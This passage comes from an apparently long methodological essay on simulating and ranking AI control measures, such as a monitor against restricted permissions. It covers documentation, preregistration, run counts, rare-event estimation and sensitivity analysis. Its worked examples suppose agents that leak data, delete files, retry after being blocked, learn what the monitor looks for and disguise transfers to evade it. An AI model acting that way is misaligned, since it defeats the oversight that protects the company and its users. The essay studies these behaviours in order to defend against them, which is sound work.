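| Monitor's initial catch rate | 90% of leaks, 50% of deletions | Tests on another firm's agents | Anchored |
| Monthly fall in that rate | 2 percentage points | A guess | Stipulated |
| Share that permissions stop | 40% of leaks, 80% of deletions | Engineers compared old harmful actions with the new permissions | Anchored |
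| Stopped agents that try again | All of them, once | A guess | Stipulated |

The fourth row isn't calibrated, even though the engineers used the company's own records, because those records don't show what a blocked agent would have done next.

A table like this helps a reader find the weakest assumption. Without second attempts, the monitor narrowly loses over twelve months. If its catch rate never fell, it would win, with 180 harmful actions against 240. The order changes when the catch rate falls by about 1.8 points a month. The company guessed 2, but at 1.5 the monitor would win, so the company should measure the rate of decline before doing more runs.

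EleutherAI's model would get mixed grades: its fix rate is anchored, but its evasion advantage is stipulated.

NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B (NASA, 2024), uses a similar scale to grade the data used to build a model, from 0 to 4. At level 4, all the data traces back to the real system with acceptable accuracy. At level 2, most of it traces back to formal documents, and someone has at least estimated the uncertainties. At level 0, there isn't enough evidence. The standard grades the data as a whole, but grading each value separately is more useful for a ranking, because one bad guess that affects only the monitor can distort the ranking more than ten that affect both measures equally.

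### TRACE and the modelling notebook

An ODD describes the finished model, but a reader may also want to know whether anyone tested the code, how well the results matched real data, and what the modeller tried and abandoned. Ecologists developed a companion format called TRACE to record this, and *Towards better modelling and decision support* (Grimm, Augusiak and colleagues, 2014) gave it its present form.

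TRACE has eight elements, which Ayllón, Railsback and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping modelling notebooks with TRACE*, set out in full. The first two are the problem and the model description, and the ODD goes under the second. The other six contain the evidence:

- the quality of the data behind the parameters
- the reasons for the simplifying assumptions
- tests of the code for errors
- how well the output fits observations, and how much tuning that took
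- how the results respond to changes in the parameters, and what the experiments found
- how well the model predicts data that nobody used to build it

TRACE distinguishes a good fit from a good prediction, which are easy to confuse. If the company adjusts its simulation until the output matches January's harmful actions, that match is weak evidence, because the adjustments produced it. A match with February's figures, which the company did not use for tuning, is much stronger evidence.

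Ayllón and colleagues also want modellers to keep a daily notebook, as laboratory scientists do, and report that it takes about 15 minutes a day. They are especially concerned about informal trial runs. Modellers often change a design after "playing with" the model, and if they don't write down why, the reason is usually lost. These runs can matter a great deal for a ranking. A builder might try three rules for what agents do after the monitor stops them, dislike the results of two and keep the third. The ODD would describe the third rule accurately but leave out the other two.

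### What to record about a language model

Grimm's checklists already cover actors whose decision rules come from a training process instead of a programmer. For these, the modeller should also describe the training conditions, meaning the problem the actors had to solve while they were learning. A team that uses a commercial language model usually can't do this, because the developer doesn't publish enough about the training. It can still record everything on its own side:

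- **The exact model version and the dates of the runs.** A provider can change or withdraw the model behind a familiar name.
- **The full prompts**, as the model received them. These include the hidden instructions, any description of a role, and whatever memory or earlier messages the program added.
- **The sampling settings**, such as temperature (how much randomness goes into each choice of word), the limit on length and the amount of reasoning allowed.
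- **The tools**, including what each one can do, what it returns when it fails, and whether a second language model is only pretending to be the tool.
- **The grader's prompt and version**, if a language model decides which actions count as harmful.

The grader's prompt defines the outcome, but it is easy to overlook because it isn't part of the simulated world. If the prompt counts an attempted deletion as harm, the monitor gets no credit for stopping the deletion.

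The complete transcripts are also worth keeping. A later run may not reproduce the same behaviour, even with the same settings, and nobody can run the model again once the provider retires it. With the transcripts, other researchers can at least apply a different grader and check whether the measures still rank in the same order.

### Choosing how to pick a winner before the sweep

Even a perfect ODD would not describe the sweep itself, including which measures the researchers compared, which outcome they used and what counted as winning. Grimm and colleagues compare an ODD to the list of materials in a laboratory report, which leaves the methods still to describe. They considered extending the format to experiments but decided that this was a separate job. Researchers can settle the details of the sweep before running it by registering them, which means recording them in a dated and preferably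 public document. OpenAI has registered hypotheses about its own simulated deployments in this way.

Registration matters because a sweep produces many outcomes, and someone who chooses among them afterwards can nearly always find one that favours the measure they prefer. Suppose two measures are equally good, and the program records seven unrelated outcomes. Chance will put the preferred measure ahead on at least one of them 127 times out of 128. Even if the analyst accepts only differences so large that chance would produce them one time in twenty, the probability of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or 30%. Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

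The same thing happens when researchers tune one measure and not the other. Suppose the company tries ten settings of the monitor, once each, and every setting really lets through an average of 20 harmful actions a month, the same as restricted permissions. The lowest of the ten counts will be about 13 on average, so the monitor appears to let through seven fewer harmful actions than restricted permissions when it is actually no better. Running the best-scoring setting again with new seeds would expose this.

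More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help when the ranking of the measures depends on which outcome is counted. The monitor beats restricted permissions over six months but not over twelve, and not even in the first month if a deletion counts as two leaks. All three results are correct, so an analyst who likes the monitor can report only the six-month count without giving a false number.

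The company's registration could fit on a page. It would list the exact version and budget of each measure, the parameter values to sweep, and one main outcome, such as damage over twelve months with a deletion counting as two leaks. It would also include a rule for deciding the winner. For example, a measure might win if it does at least 5% less damage than its rival in nine out of ten settings, with any other result counting as a tie. The company can still report other outcomes if it labels them as extras.

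Preregistration works less well for simulations than for clinical trials. A drug company can't secretly run its trial first, but a modeller can run a sweep, look at the results and then register the analysis that gave the preferred answer. Modelling also involves trial and error, so a researcher can't sensibly fix everything at the start. A reasonable compromise is to explore freely, record those runs in the notebook, freeze the program and then register the final sweep before running it. An outsider could also supply some of the settings after the freeze, so that the modeller can't have already seen the results for those settings.

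Failures belong in the record as well. Grimm and colleagues warn against listing only the patterns that a model reproduced. They compare this to inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results. If the company expected its simulation to match the logs on deletions and the simulation never did, the ODD should include that mismatch.

### How much evidence a decision needs

All this takes time, and a quick sweep to generate ideas needs less documentation than one used to decide what a hospital buys. Engineers handle this by defining a context of use, a statement of the exact job a simulation will do in a decision. The best-known version is V&V 40, a standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). As *In silico trials* describes the process, the user starts with a question, states what part the simulation will play in answering it, assesses the risk of relying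 on it and then sets goals for the evidence. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* divides this risk into the model's influence compared with the other evidence available, and the consequence of a wrong decision. The engineering association NAFEMS recommends setting the evidence goals before running the simulation, partly to limit how much testing and documentation a project has to do.

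Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied the standard to two uses of one simulation, which predicts how metal plates for broken ribs behave when they bend. In the first use, the simulation was the only evidence that adding screw holes would not weaken a plate. In the second, it supplemented physical tests of plates with a new shape. A wrong answer would do similar harm in both cases, but the first use had the higher risk because it relied more on the simulation. Park and Lee held the work for both uses to the stricter level.

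Park and Lee's study also shows how much the standard leaves to its users. They planned to reach at least the middle grade on every factor that had three grades, but tested the plates under only one condition, which earns the lowest grade for the number of conditions. The simulation matched physical tests to within 5% and predicted that extra holes would change performance by less than 0.2%. They acknowledge that nobody checked this prediction by bending a real plate with extra holes.

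NASA puts the same two considerations on a grid, with five levels of influence and five of consequence. Suppose the company has no evidence except its simulation, and a wrong choice would have moderate consequences. NASA calls this level of influence "controlling", and the combination falls in the red zone, where the whole standard applies. If the company also has some test results from its real deployment, the influence drops to "minor" and the decision moves to the green zone, where the company doesn't have to follow the standard. A small trial can therefore save a lot of simulation work. But if the consequence is catastrophic, such as a death, the decision is never in the green zone, whatever the simulation's influence.

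NASA also requires modellers to warn decision-makers about unmet criteria, broken assumptions and known defects. Modellers must include an estimate or description of the uncertainty, or say clearly that they have neither. A draft NASA handbook (2026) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

These rules are awkward for AI safety because simulation is attractive for studying rare and severe harms, for which the standards require the most evidence and the least real-world evidence is available. According to guidance on V&V 40 from NIBIB, a US biomedical research institute, the user may need to change the context of use if the evidence plan isn't achievable. A sweep might not justify spending the company's whole budget on the monitor, but the company could still use it to choose which measure to try first on low-stakes tasks, where a wrong ranking would waste a month.

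## How many runs it takes to tell two measures apart

Even if the company's model has the correct catch rates and leaves nothing out, so that a simulated month is just like a real one, the sweep can still rank the measures wrongly because every run depends on random draws. In the first month, ignoring second attempts, the monitor lets through 15 harmful actions on average and restricted permissions let through 20, so the monitor is better. But if the company runs each measure only once, the monitor can let through more harmful actions than restricted permissions by chance.

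How often this happens depends on how much the counts vary. When many tasks each have a small, independent chance of going wrong, the monthly count closely follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. The two counts therefore have variances of 15 and 20. Because the runs are separate, these variances add, and the difference between the counts has a variance of 35. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 5.9, which is larger than the true gap of 5.

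Statisticians call the chance of picking the better measure the probability of correct selection. If the company runs each measure *n* times and picks the one with the lower average, this probability is approximately

Φ(√*n* × *d* / *s*)

Here *d* is the true gap between the two averages, and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between one run of each measure. Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below *x*. The √*n* appears because averaging over *n* runs divides the standard deviation of the difference by √*n*.

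With one run of each measure, the probability is Φ(5/5.9) = Φ(0.85), or about 80%. With four runs of each, it is Φ(1.69), or about 95%. In general, reaching 95% requires *n* to be at least (1.645 × *s*/*d*)², because 95% of the bell curve lies below 1.645.

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed if the variance stays the same. If restricted permissions let through 16 harmful actions instead of 20, the gap falls to 1, the variance to 31, and the company needs about 84 runs of each measure. Five runs, the number Aiersilan and Savitt used for each setting, are enough only when the gap is at least about three-quarters of *s*. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticizes many earlier simulations with language-model actors for relying on a single run.

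More runs show which measure is better on average, but real months vary just as much. Even if the monitor is better on average, a company using restricted permissions would have a better month than one using the monitor about one time in five.

### Giving both measures the same month

The company needs fewer runs if it tests both measures on the same simulated harmful actions. If each measure catches them independently of the other, both miss an average of 50 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 6 of the 50 harmful actions, and these cancel out when the company subtracts one count from the other. That leaves 9 that only the monitor misses and 14 that only permissions miss. The variance of the difference is then 9 + 14 = 23 instead of 35, so three runs are enough.

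This technique is called common random numbers. The company can take it further by drawing one number between 0 and 1 for each harmful action and using it for both measures. The monitor catches the action if the number is below 0.7, and permissions catch it if the number is below 0.6. Permissions then never stop anything the monitor misses, which is unrealistic. But each measure still stops the right share of actions, so both averages stay correct, and the variance of the difference drops to 5.

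| Average harmful actions | Separate draws | Same actions, independent catches | Same actions, one draw for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 against 20 | 4 runs | 3 runs | 1 run |
| 15 against 16 | 84 runs | 58 runs | 3 runs |

Using the same seed for both measures is usually not enough to achieve this. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues explain why in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024). Most of the disease simulations they discuss take every random number from one long list. As soon as one version of the simulation uses a number that the other doesn't, every later number is used for something different. In the company's program, when the monitor stops an agent and the agent tries again, the retry uses an extra number. From then on, every task in the monitor's run gets a number that was used for something else in the permissions run,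 and the two months have little in common.

Klein and colleagues fix this by giving each kind of decision its own list of random numbers and matching the numbers to individual actors and time steps. They compared the method with ordinary simulations that already shared a seed. In a model of a package to prevent severe bleeding after childbirth, it cut the number of runs needed to estimate deaths averted by a factor of 38 when 10% of women received the package, but only by a factor of 3 at 90% coverage. In a model of HIV prevention, the factor fell from 24 after five years to 1.4 after fifty, because the programme eventually affected almost everyone and the two simulated populations diverged. The method would probably also help less with a safety measure that changes what most agents do.

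The company can get a good estimate of how much common random numbers help from the paired runs alone. It adds up the variances of the two separate counts and compares the total with the variance of the difference. If the variance of the difference isn't clearly smaller, the pairing has failed. This estimate doesn't require running the simulation again without common random numbers, although *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) repeats textbook advice that doing so is the only way to find out how much they help.

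### The smallest gap worth finding

Extra runs of a simple simulation take almost no compute, so a researcher can do enough of them to make nearly any difference between two measures statistically significant. If the monitor lets through 15 harmful actions a month and permissions let through 15.1, about 8,100 runs of each will put them in the right order 95% of the time. But that difference amounts to only about one harmful action a year, so it is hardly worth detecting.

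Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, object to significance tests in simulation studies for this reason. They suggest adding runs until the estimated variance, divided by the mean, stops changing by more than a preset amount. For paired runs, they rightly insist on using the variance of the difference. Their rule is a reasonable way to avoid both tiny samples and wasted computing, but it doesn't give a probability that the chosen measure is better.

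Deciding in advance which gaps matter is more useful for a ranking. The statistician Robert Bechhofer introduced the indifference zone for this purpose in 1954. Its width is the smallest difference worth detecting, and the user accepts either option if the true gap is smaller. The company might set the width at 2 harmful actions a month and write that into its registration before the sweep.

Bechhofer's method belongs to a branch of statistics called ranking and selection. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) derives his formula for the number of runs each option needs, 2*h*²*σ*²/*δ*². Here *σ*² is the variance of one option's result, which Bechhofer assumed was known and the same for all options, and *δ* is the width of the indifference zone. The multiplier *h* grows with the number of options. At 95% it is 1.645 for two options, which gives the same answer as the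 earlier formula, and about 2.42 for ten. With a variance of 20 and a zone of 2, the company needs 28 runs of each measure if it has two candidates (56 in total) and 59 of each if it has ten (590 in total).

The formula is cautious because it assumes the worst case, in which the nine losing measures are all exactly 2 behind the winner. Usually some are much further behind, and the company can drop them early. Nelson (2022), in *Let's Do Ranking & Selection*, gives an example with eleven artificial options whose true averages are 0.1 apart. A procedure that compares the remaining options after every round eliminated the worst one after 422 runs and the runner-up after 2,035. Such procedures use stricter thresholds than an ordinary test, which would produce too many false winners if it were repeated until one measure won.

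Some procedures guarantee a 95% chance of picking the best option, provided that it leads by at least *δ*. Others guarantee a 95% chance of picking an option within *δ* of the best, however close the options are. Hong and colleagues point out that a procedure can meet the first guarantee but not the second. The company should want the second, because it doesn't know whether its best measure leads by 2. A widely used procedure by Yosef Rinott provides both guarantees when results are normally distributed. It uses a small batch of runs to estimate each option's variance, then calculates how many more runs each option needs.

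### Dividing up a fixed budget of runs

Sometimes the company can't do as many runs as a guarantee requires, especially if its simulated agents are real language models. It can then fix the total number of runs and choose how to divide them among the measures. Optimal computing budget allocation gives more runs to measures whose results are noisy or close to the leader's. Each measure behind the leader gets a share proportional to the variance of its results divided by the square of its gap from the leader.

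Suppose the company adds a third measure, weekly audits, which lets through 30 harmful actions a month. The monitor lets through 5 fewer than permissions and 15 fewer than audits. Permissions get a weight of 20/5² = 0.8 and audits 30/15² = 0.13, so permissions should have six times as many runs as audits. A separate formula sets the monitor's share. Out of 100 runs, the monitor gets about 43, permissions 49 and audits 8. In practice the company doesn't know the gaps in advance, so it starts with a few runs of each measure and updates the shares as results come in.

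This method has no guarantee, and it is hard to combine with common random numbers. Nelson notes that procedures using them usually require the same number of runs for every option. Pairing the runs is probably the better choice when there are only two or three measures. With fifty, the company saves more runs by not wasting them on clearly poor measures.

### Groups instead of a league table

Picking the best measure is easier than ranking them all, since a full ranking is wrong if any two neighbours are in the wrong order. Suppose five measures let through 15, 16, 20, 21 and 30 harmful actions on average, and the company runs each one 20 times with separate draws. It has about a 79% chance of ordering the first two correctly and a 76% chance for the third and fourth, so the full ranking will be right only about 60% of the time. But the results will almost always put the first two ahead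 of the next two, and all four ahead of the last. A report with three groups would therefore be much more reliable than one with five ranks, and nearly as useful to someone choosing a measure.

Nelson shows how to find the top group when nobody knows the true averages. The procedure keeps every option that the runs haven't shown to be worse than another, and the resulting group contains the true best with 95% confidence. In a model of a queue with 100 possible service speeds, ten runs of each speed left 16 candidates, and a hundred runs of each left seven. Ten runs of each with common random numbers, which pair the runs across speeds, left only three, so pairing narrowed the group more than running the simulation ten times as often.

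The measures in a group like this may not be equally good, but there haven't been enough runs to tell them apart, so the company can reasonably choose among them by price or convenience.

### Harms too rare to count

The worst harms may not occur in the simulation. If an event has probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of never seeing it in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* of about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a disaster, the company can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet had a particular complication.

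Suppose the worst thing an agent can do to a company is leak its entire customer database, and this happens in 1 month out of 10,000 under the monitor and 1 out of 5,000 under restricted permissions. The monitor halves the risk, but if the company does 1,000 one-month runs of each measure, there is a 74% chance that no leak occurs under either one. Both then get the same upper limit of 0.3% on the monthly risk of a leak. Ranking the measures correctly 95% of the time would take about 81,000 runs of each, or roughly 800 million simulated tasks per measure at 10,000 tasks a month. A simulation made of equations might manage this, but one that calls a language model for every task almost certainly couldn't.

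Two measures can have equally clean test records and still differ in how safe they are. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten tests at each step. They calculate how many attempts at individual steps the agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has already passed. So a monitor that ends the whole session when it catches something could be much safer than a locked folder that leaves the agent's progress intact. The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in deployment than it was in the tests, which the tests can't confirm.

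Small samples can also rank AI models in a misleading order. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Llama looked safer than Qwen in small samples, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per request. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

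### Making rare events common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling is the standard way to study rare events with fewer runs. The researcher changes the simulation so that the event happens more often, then gives each occurrence less weight to correct for the change. Each run's weight is its probability in the original simulation divided by its probability in the altered one.

Suppose the company's database leaks happen only when the monitor is offline. The monitor is offline in 1% of months, and a leak occurs in 1% of those, or 1 month in 10,000 overall. The company knows the first figure but needs the simulation to find the second. It therefore takes the monitor offline in half of its simulated months and gives each leak a weight of 0.01/0.5, or one-fiftieth. It would expect one leak in 10,000 ordinary runs, but 50 in 10,000 altered runs. Weighting those 50 leaks gives the correct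 rate of 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 14% of that rate.

This method can underestimate the risk when the researcher overlooks a route to disaster. Suppose agents can also leak the database while the monitor is online, by disguising the transfer, and this causes a leak in another 1 month in 10,000. The altered simulation spends less time with the monitor online, so these leaks are rarer in it, and there is about a 60% chance that none occurs in the 10,000 runs. If none does, the company reports half of the true risk, still with a standard error of about 14%. If one does, it has a weight of almost 2, and the estimate jumps to about 3 in 10,000. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but the company will probably use it only once. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves for a case with two routes to failure that an estimate can be far too low while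 its measured error looks small. In a ranking, this error favours whichever measure has the overlooked route.

For language models, researchers can alter the simulation by altering the model itself. Angell and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from it and reweighted them. They matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a commercial model usually doesn't have.

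Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event, and weaken the retraining when the weights become unstable. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they had estimated separately. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, it was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. However, with 128 samples per estimate from the small model GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for such events fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. That could be accurate enough to show whether a risk is nearer one in a million or one in a billion, but not to show which of two measures is better if one merely halves the risk.

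*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. It samples from the original model and periodically shifts sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for the rare event. It still depends on recognising those answers early, so it may miss events that arise in unfamiliar ways.

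### What more runs can't fix

Averaging over more runs reduces chance error, because luck varies from run to run and tends to cancel out. It doesn't reduce the error from a wrong catch rate, which is the same in every run. Suppose the monitor really stops 55% of harmful actions, but the company's program says 70%. The monitor then lets through 22.5 harmful actions a month, compared with 20 for restricted permissions, but in the program it lets through only 15 on average. The monitor looks better in 80% of comparisons with one run of each measure, 95% with four runs of each, and practically all with a hundred, so extra runs make the company more likely to buy the wrong measure.

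The guarantees of ranking and selection have the same limit, since they only cover which option is best in the simulation. Wu and Zhou (2017), in *Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty*, warn that many of these procedures can fail when users ignore errors in inputs estimated from limited data. They propose splitting one budget between collecting data and running the simulation. In the hospital sweep, for example, another 1,000 runs of each regime would have added almost nothing, but a month spent measuring real detection rates could have changed the ranking.

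## Finding the assumptions that reverse a ranking

If the company isn't sure of the monitor's catch rate, it can change the rate, run the program again and see whether the monitor still comes first. This is the simplest kind of sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a result depends on each number and assumption behind it. To choose between two measures, the company mainly needs to find the plausible assumptions that would reverse their ranking.

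### Changing one thing at a time

Most people start with their best guesses and change them one at a time, trying the lowest and highest plausible values of each while holding the others fixed. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons modellers like this method. Any change in the result must come from the one input that changed. Modellers trust their best guesses and don't want to stray far from them. And a program is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once.

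But two changes can reverse a ranking together when neither does so alone. Suppose the company doesn't know whether stopped agents try again, or whether they learn from being stopped. If they learn, the monitor's catch rates are 30 percentage points lower on the second attempt. The first month then has four possible results:

| Assumption | Harmful actions under the monitor | Under restricted permissions |
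|---|---|---|
| Agents neither try again nor learn | 15 | 20 |
| They learn but never try again | 15 | 20 |
| They try again but don't learn | 23.5 | 30 |
| They try again and learn | 34 | 30 |

Someone who starts from the first row and changes one assumption at a time will see only the first three rows and report that the monitor always wins. The fourth row differs because the assumptions interact, so that learning does harm only when agents try again.

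A ranking can also reverse without any interaction between changes. If the monitor leads by 5 actions and two changes each reduce that lead by 3, it stays ahead after either change alone but falls behind after both. In a model this simple, the company could predict the reversal by adding up the separate effects, but it can't do so when the changes interact.

Changing one input at a time misses many more combinations as the number of inputs grows. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof. Each uncertain input is scaled so that its range has length 1, and the inputs become the sides of a cube with the best guesses at its centre. One-at-a-time changes go straight out from the centre by at most ½, so they never leave the ball that just fits inside the cube. With three inputs, this ball fills 52% of the cube. With ten, it fills π<sup>5</sup>/120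 × (½)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.25%, and the method only tries points along ten straight lines within it. Nearly all the rest of the cube is towards the corners, where several guesses are badly wrong at once.

This doesn't prove that the model behaves unexpectedly in the corners. In a linear model, each input always has the same effect, so changing inputs one at a time reveals everything about the model. Few models are linear, though. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that only 7% used a clearly linear model. Even so, 34% of the papers changed inputs one at a time, while 41% used global methods, which change them together. The rest were unclear or contained no sensitivity analysis.

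Ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg (2016), in *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?*, still recommend starting with an extended one-at-a-time analysis for agent-based models, because it helps uncover a model's mechanisms and the patterns it produces. They tried several methods on a model of agents harvesting a renewable resource, and none gave a complete picture. Changing one input at a time is a good way to learn how a simulation works, but it provides only weak evidence that a ranking will hold.

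### Morris screening and Sobol indices

Morris proposed a cheap global method in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991). It still changes one input at a time, but from many different starting points. Each change gives an elementary effect, which is the change in the output *y* divided by the size of the step Δ:

*d*<sub>*i*</sub> = [*y*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> + Δ, …, *x*<sub>*k*</sub>) − *y*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*k*</sub>)] / Δ

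The analyst picks a random starting point and changes each of the *k* inputs once, in random order, without resetting any. This path takes *k* + 1 settings and gives one elementary effect for each input. Ten to fifty paths are typical. If an input's effects vary a lot from path to path, its influence on the output is either nonlinear or dependent on other inputs.

Morris summarised each input by the average of its effects, μ, and their standard deviation. Positive and negative effects cancel out in μ, so Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007) added μ*, the average size of the effects ignoring their signs, in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*. If μ* is high and μ is near zero, the input raises the result for some values of the other inputs and lowers it for others.

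This is very useful for a ranking if the output is the monitor's lead over restricted permissions. In the four-row table, the lead is 5, 5, 6.5 and −4. Letting agents try again adds 1.5 to the lead if they don't learn but subtracts 9 if they do, so μ is −3.75 and μ* is 5.25. Letting them learn changes nothing if they can't try again but subtracts 10.5 if they can, so μ is −5.25 and μ* is 5.25. Ignoring sign, the two assumptions have equally large effects on average, but learning never increases the monitor's lead, whereas trying again can increase or reduce it.

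Sobol indices give a fuller answer at a higher price. They divide up the variance of the output, as Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022) explain in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*. Each input has two indices:

*S*<sub>*i*</sub> = Var(E[*Y* | *X*<sub>*i*</sub>]) / Var(*Y*)

*T*<sub>*i*</sub> = E[Var(*Y* | all inputs except *X*<sub>*i*</sub>)] / Var(*Y*)

To get the first-order index *S*<sub>*i*</sub>, the analyst fixes one input, averages the output over all the others, and measures how much that average moves as the fixed value changes. The index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of that input. The total index *T*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share that would remain, on average, if someone learned the true values of all the other inputs, so it includes every interaction involving that input. When no inputs interact,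 the two indices are equal and the first-order indices add up to 1.

If the company thinks the four rows are equally likely, the first-order index is 0.20 for trying again and 0.40 for learning. Their interaction accounts for the remaining 0.40. Adding this to each first-order index gives total indices of 0.60 and 0.80.

The methods differ greatly in cost. The last column is for a simulation with twelve uncertain inputs.

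| Method | Settings to simulate | With 12 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, low and high | 2*k* + 1 | 25 |
| Morris, 10 paths | 10(*k* + 1) | 130 |
| Sobol total indices, 1,000 base points | 1,000(*k* + 1) | 13,000 |

The company has to simulate both measures at every setting, usually with several seeds. With six seeds, the Sobol analysis takes 156,000 runs, which is manageable for a set of equations but far too many for most simulations that use language models. Estimating first-order indices can take far fewer runs. Lo Piano and colleagues note that an analyst can estimate them by plotting the output against one input and smoothing the scatter, so the company may be able to reuse a random sweep it has already done. Campolongo and colleagues show how to change a whole group of inputs at once, such as everything that describes the monitor. This saves runs when there are hundreds of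 inputs, but it doesn't show which input in the group matters.

### Analysing the monitor's lead

Doing a separate sensitivity analysis for each safety measure can lead the company to study a quantity that doesn't affect the ranking. Suppose the monthly total of harmful actions could be anywhere from 10 to 90, and the monitor's catch rate *r* anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The total explains all the variation in harm under restricted permissions, and by itself 54% of the variation under the monitor, so it looks like the most important thing to measure. But the monitor ranks higher whenever *r* is above 0.6, whatever the total, so measuring the total would not help the company choose.

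The company should instead simulate both measures for each draw of the inputs and analyse the difference between their results. If *r* is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 0.9, and *b*, the share that permissions stop, is fixed at 0.6, the monitor ranks higher whenever *r* is above 0.6, which happens in 75% of draws.

If the agents learn what the monitor looks for, its catch rate *r* falls by an amount *a*, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.3. The monitor then wins only if *r* − *a* is above 0.6, which happens in 37.5% of draws.

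The monitor's lead, as a share of all harmful actions, is *r* − *a* − *b*. The variance of a uniform variable is its width squared divided by 12, so *r* contributes 0.16/12 and *a* contributes 0.09/12. Because the variables don't interact, their Sobol indices are their shares of the total variance, which are 0.16/0.25 = 0.64 for *r* and 0.09/0.25 = 0.36 for *a*.

These indices describe the size of the lead, not which measure is ahead. If permissions stopped only 10% of harmful actions, the indices would still be 0.64 and 0.36, but the monitor would win every time. A company that cares only about the order can analyse the winner directly, with an output of 1 when the monitor is ahead and 0 when it isn't. The first-order indices are then 0.47 for *r* and 0.20 for *a*, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.33. This interaction, which was absent for the lead, arises because a change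 in *a* can change the winner only when the two measures are close. If *r* is 0.5, for example, the monitor loses at any level of adaptation.

The share of draws also doesn't show how much harm the wrong choice would cause in each one. Regret measures this as the extra harm the company suffers compared with the choice it would have made if it had known the true values. Regret from choosing the monitor is highest at *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.3, when the monitor lets through 40 harmful actions, compared with 20 under permissions. Regret from choosing permissions is highest at *r* = 0.9 and *a* = 0, when 20 harmful actions occur, compared with 5 under the monitor.

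| With 50 harmful actions a month | No adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Draws in which the monitor wins | 75% | 37.5% |
| Monitor's average lead | 5 | −2.5 |
| Largest regret from choosing the monitor | 5 | 20 |
| Largest regret from choosing permissions | 15 | 15 |

In every row, the monitor ranks above permissions without adaptation and below them with it. But if the agents can also find ways around locked folders, lowering *b* by 0 to 0.3, the monitor ranks higher in 71% of draws.

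### Why 75% of draws isn't a 75% probability

The monitor's win rate of 75% depends on the range the company chose for *r*, which was 0.5 to 0.9. With a range of 0.6 to 0.9, the same monitor would win in every draw, and with 0.3 to 0.9 it would win in half of them. A manager who reads the 75% figure will probably take it as the chance that the monitor is better. That would be correct if *r* really were equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, and if the program left out nothing important.

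The percentage also means something different from the 80% chance of picking the better measure after one run of each. More runs raise that chance, but more draws only give a more precise estimate of how often the monitor wins among the values the company chose to try.

A share of draws can be a real probability if the distributions express beliefs based on good evidence. If tests on the company's own agents support its distribution for *r*, 75% is a reasonable statement of its odds, provided the model is right. If the distribution is a range someone chose without evidence, the company should report the range along with the 75%.

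### Noise, thresholds and more than one ending

Agent-based models add a further difficulty because their output is noisy. Raising *r* from 0.7 to 0.8 reduces the monitor's average number of harmful actions from 15 to 10, but the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 5. An elementary effect calculated from one pair of runs could therefore be mostly due to chance. Using common random numbers in both runs helps reduce this noise, as it does when comparing measures.

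Second, the result can change abruptly at a threshold. If staff can read 100 alerts a day and the monitor sends 95, the backlog stays short. If it sends 105, there are 150 unread alerts after a month, and harmful actions go through before anyone reads the alerts about them. Ten more alerts a day have almost no effect at 80 but a large one at 95, so the average effect of an extra alert is misleading. Testing many values of the input, not just its two extremes, reveals such a jump.

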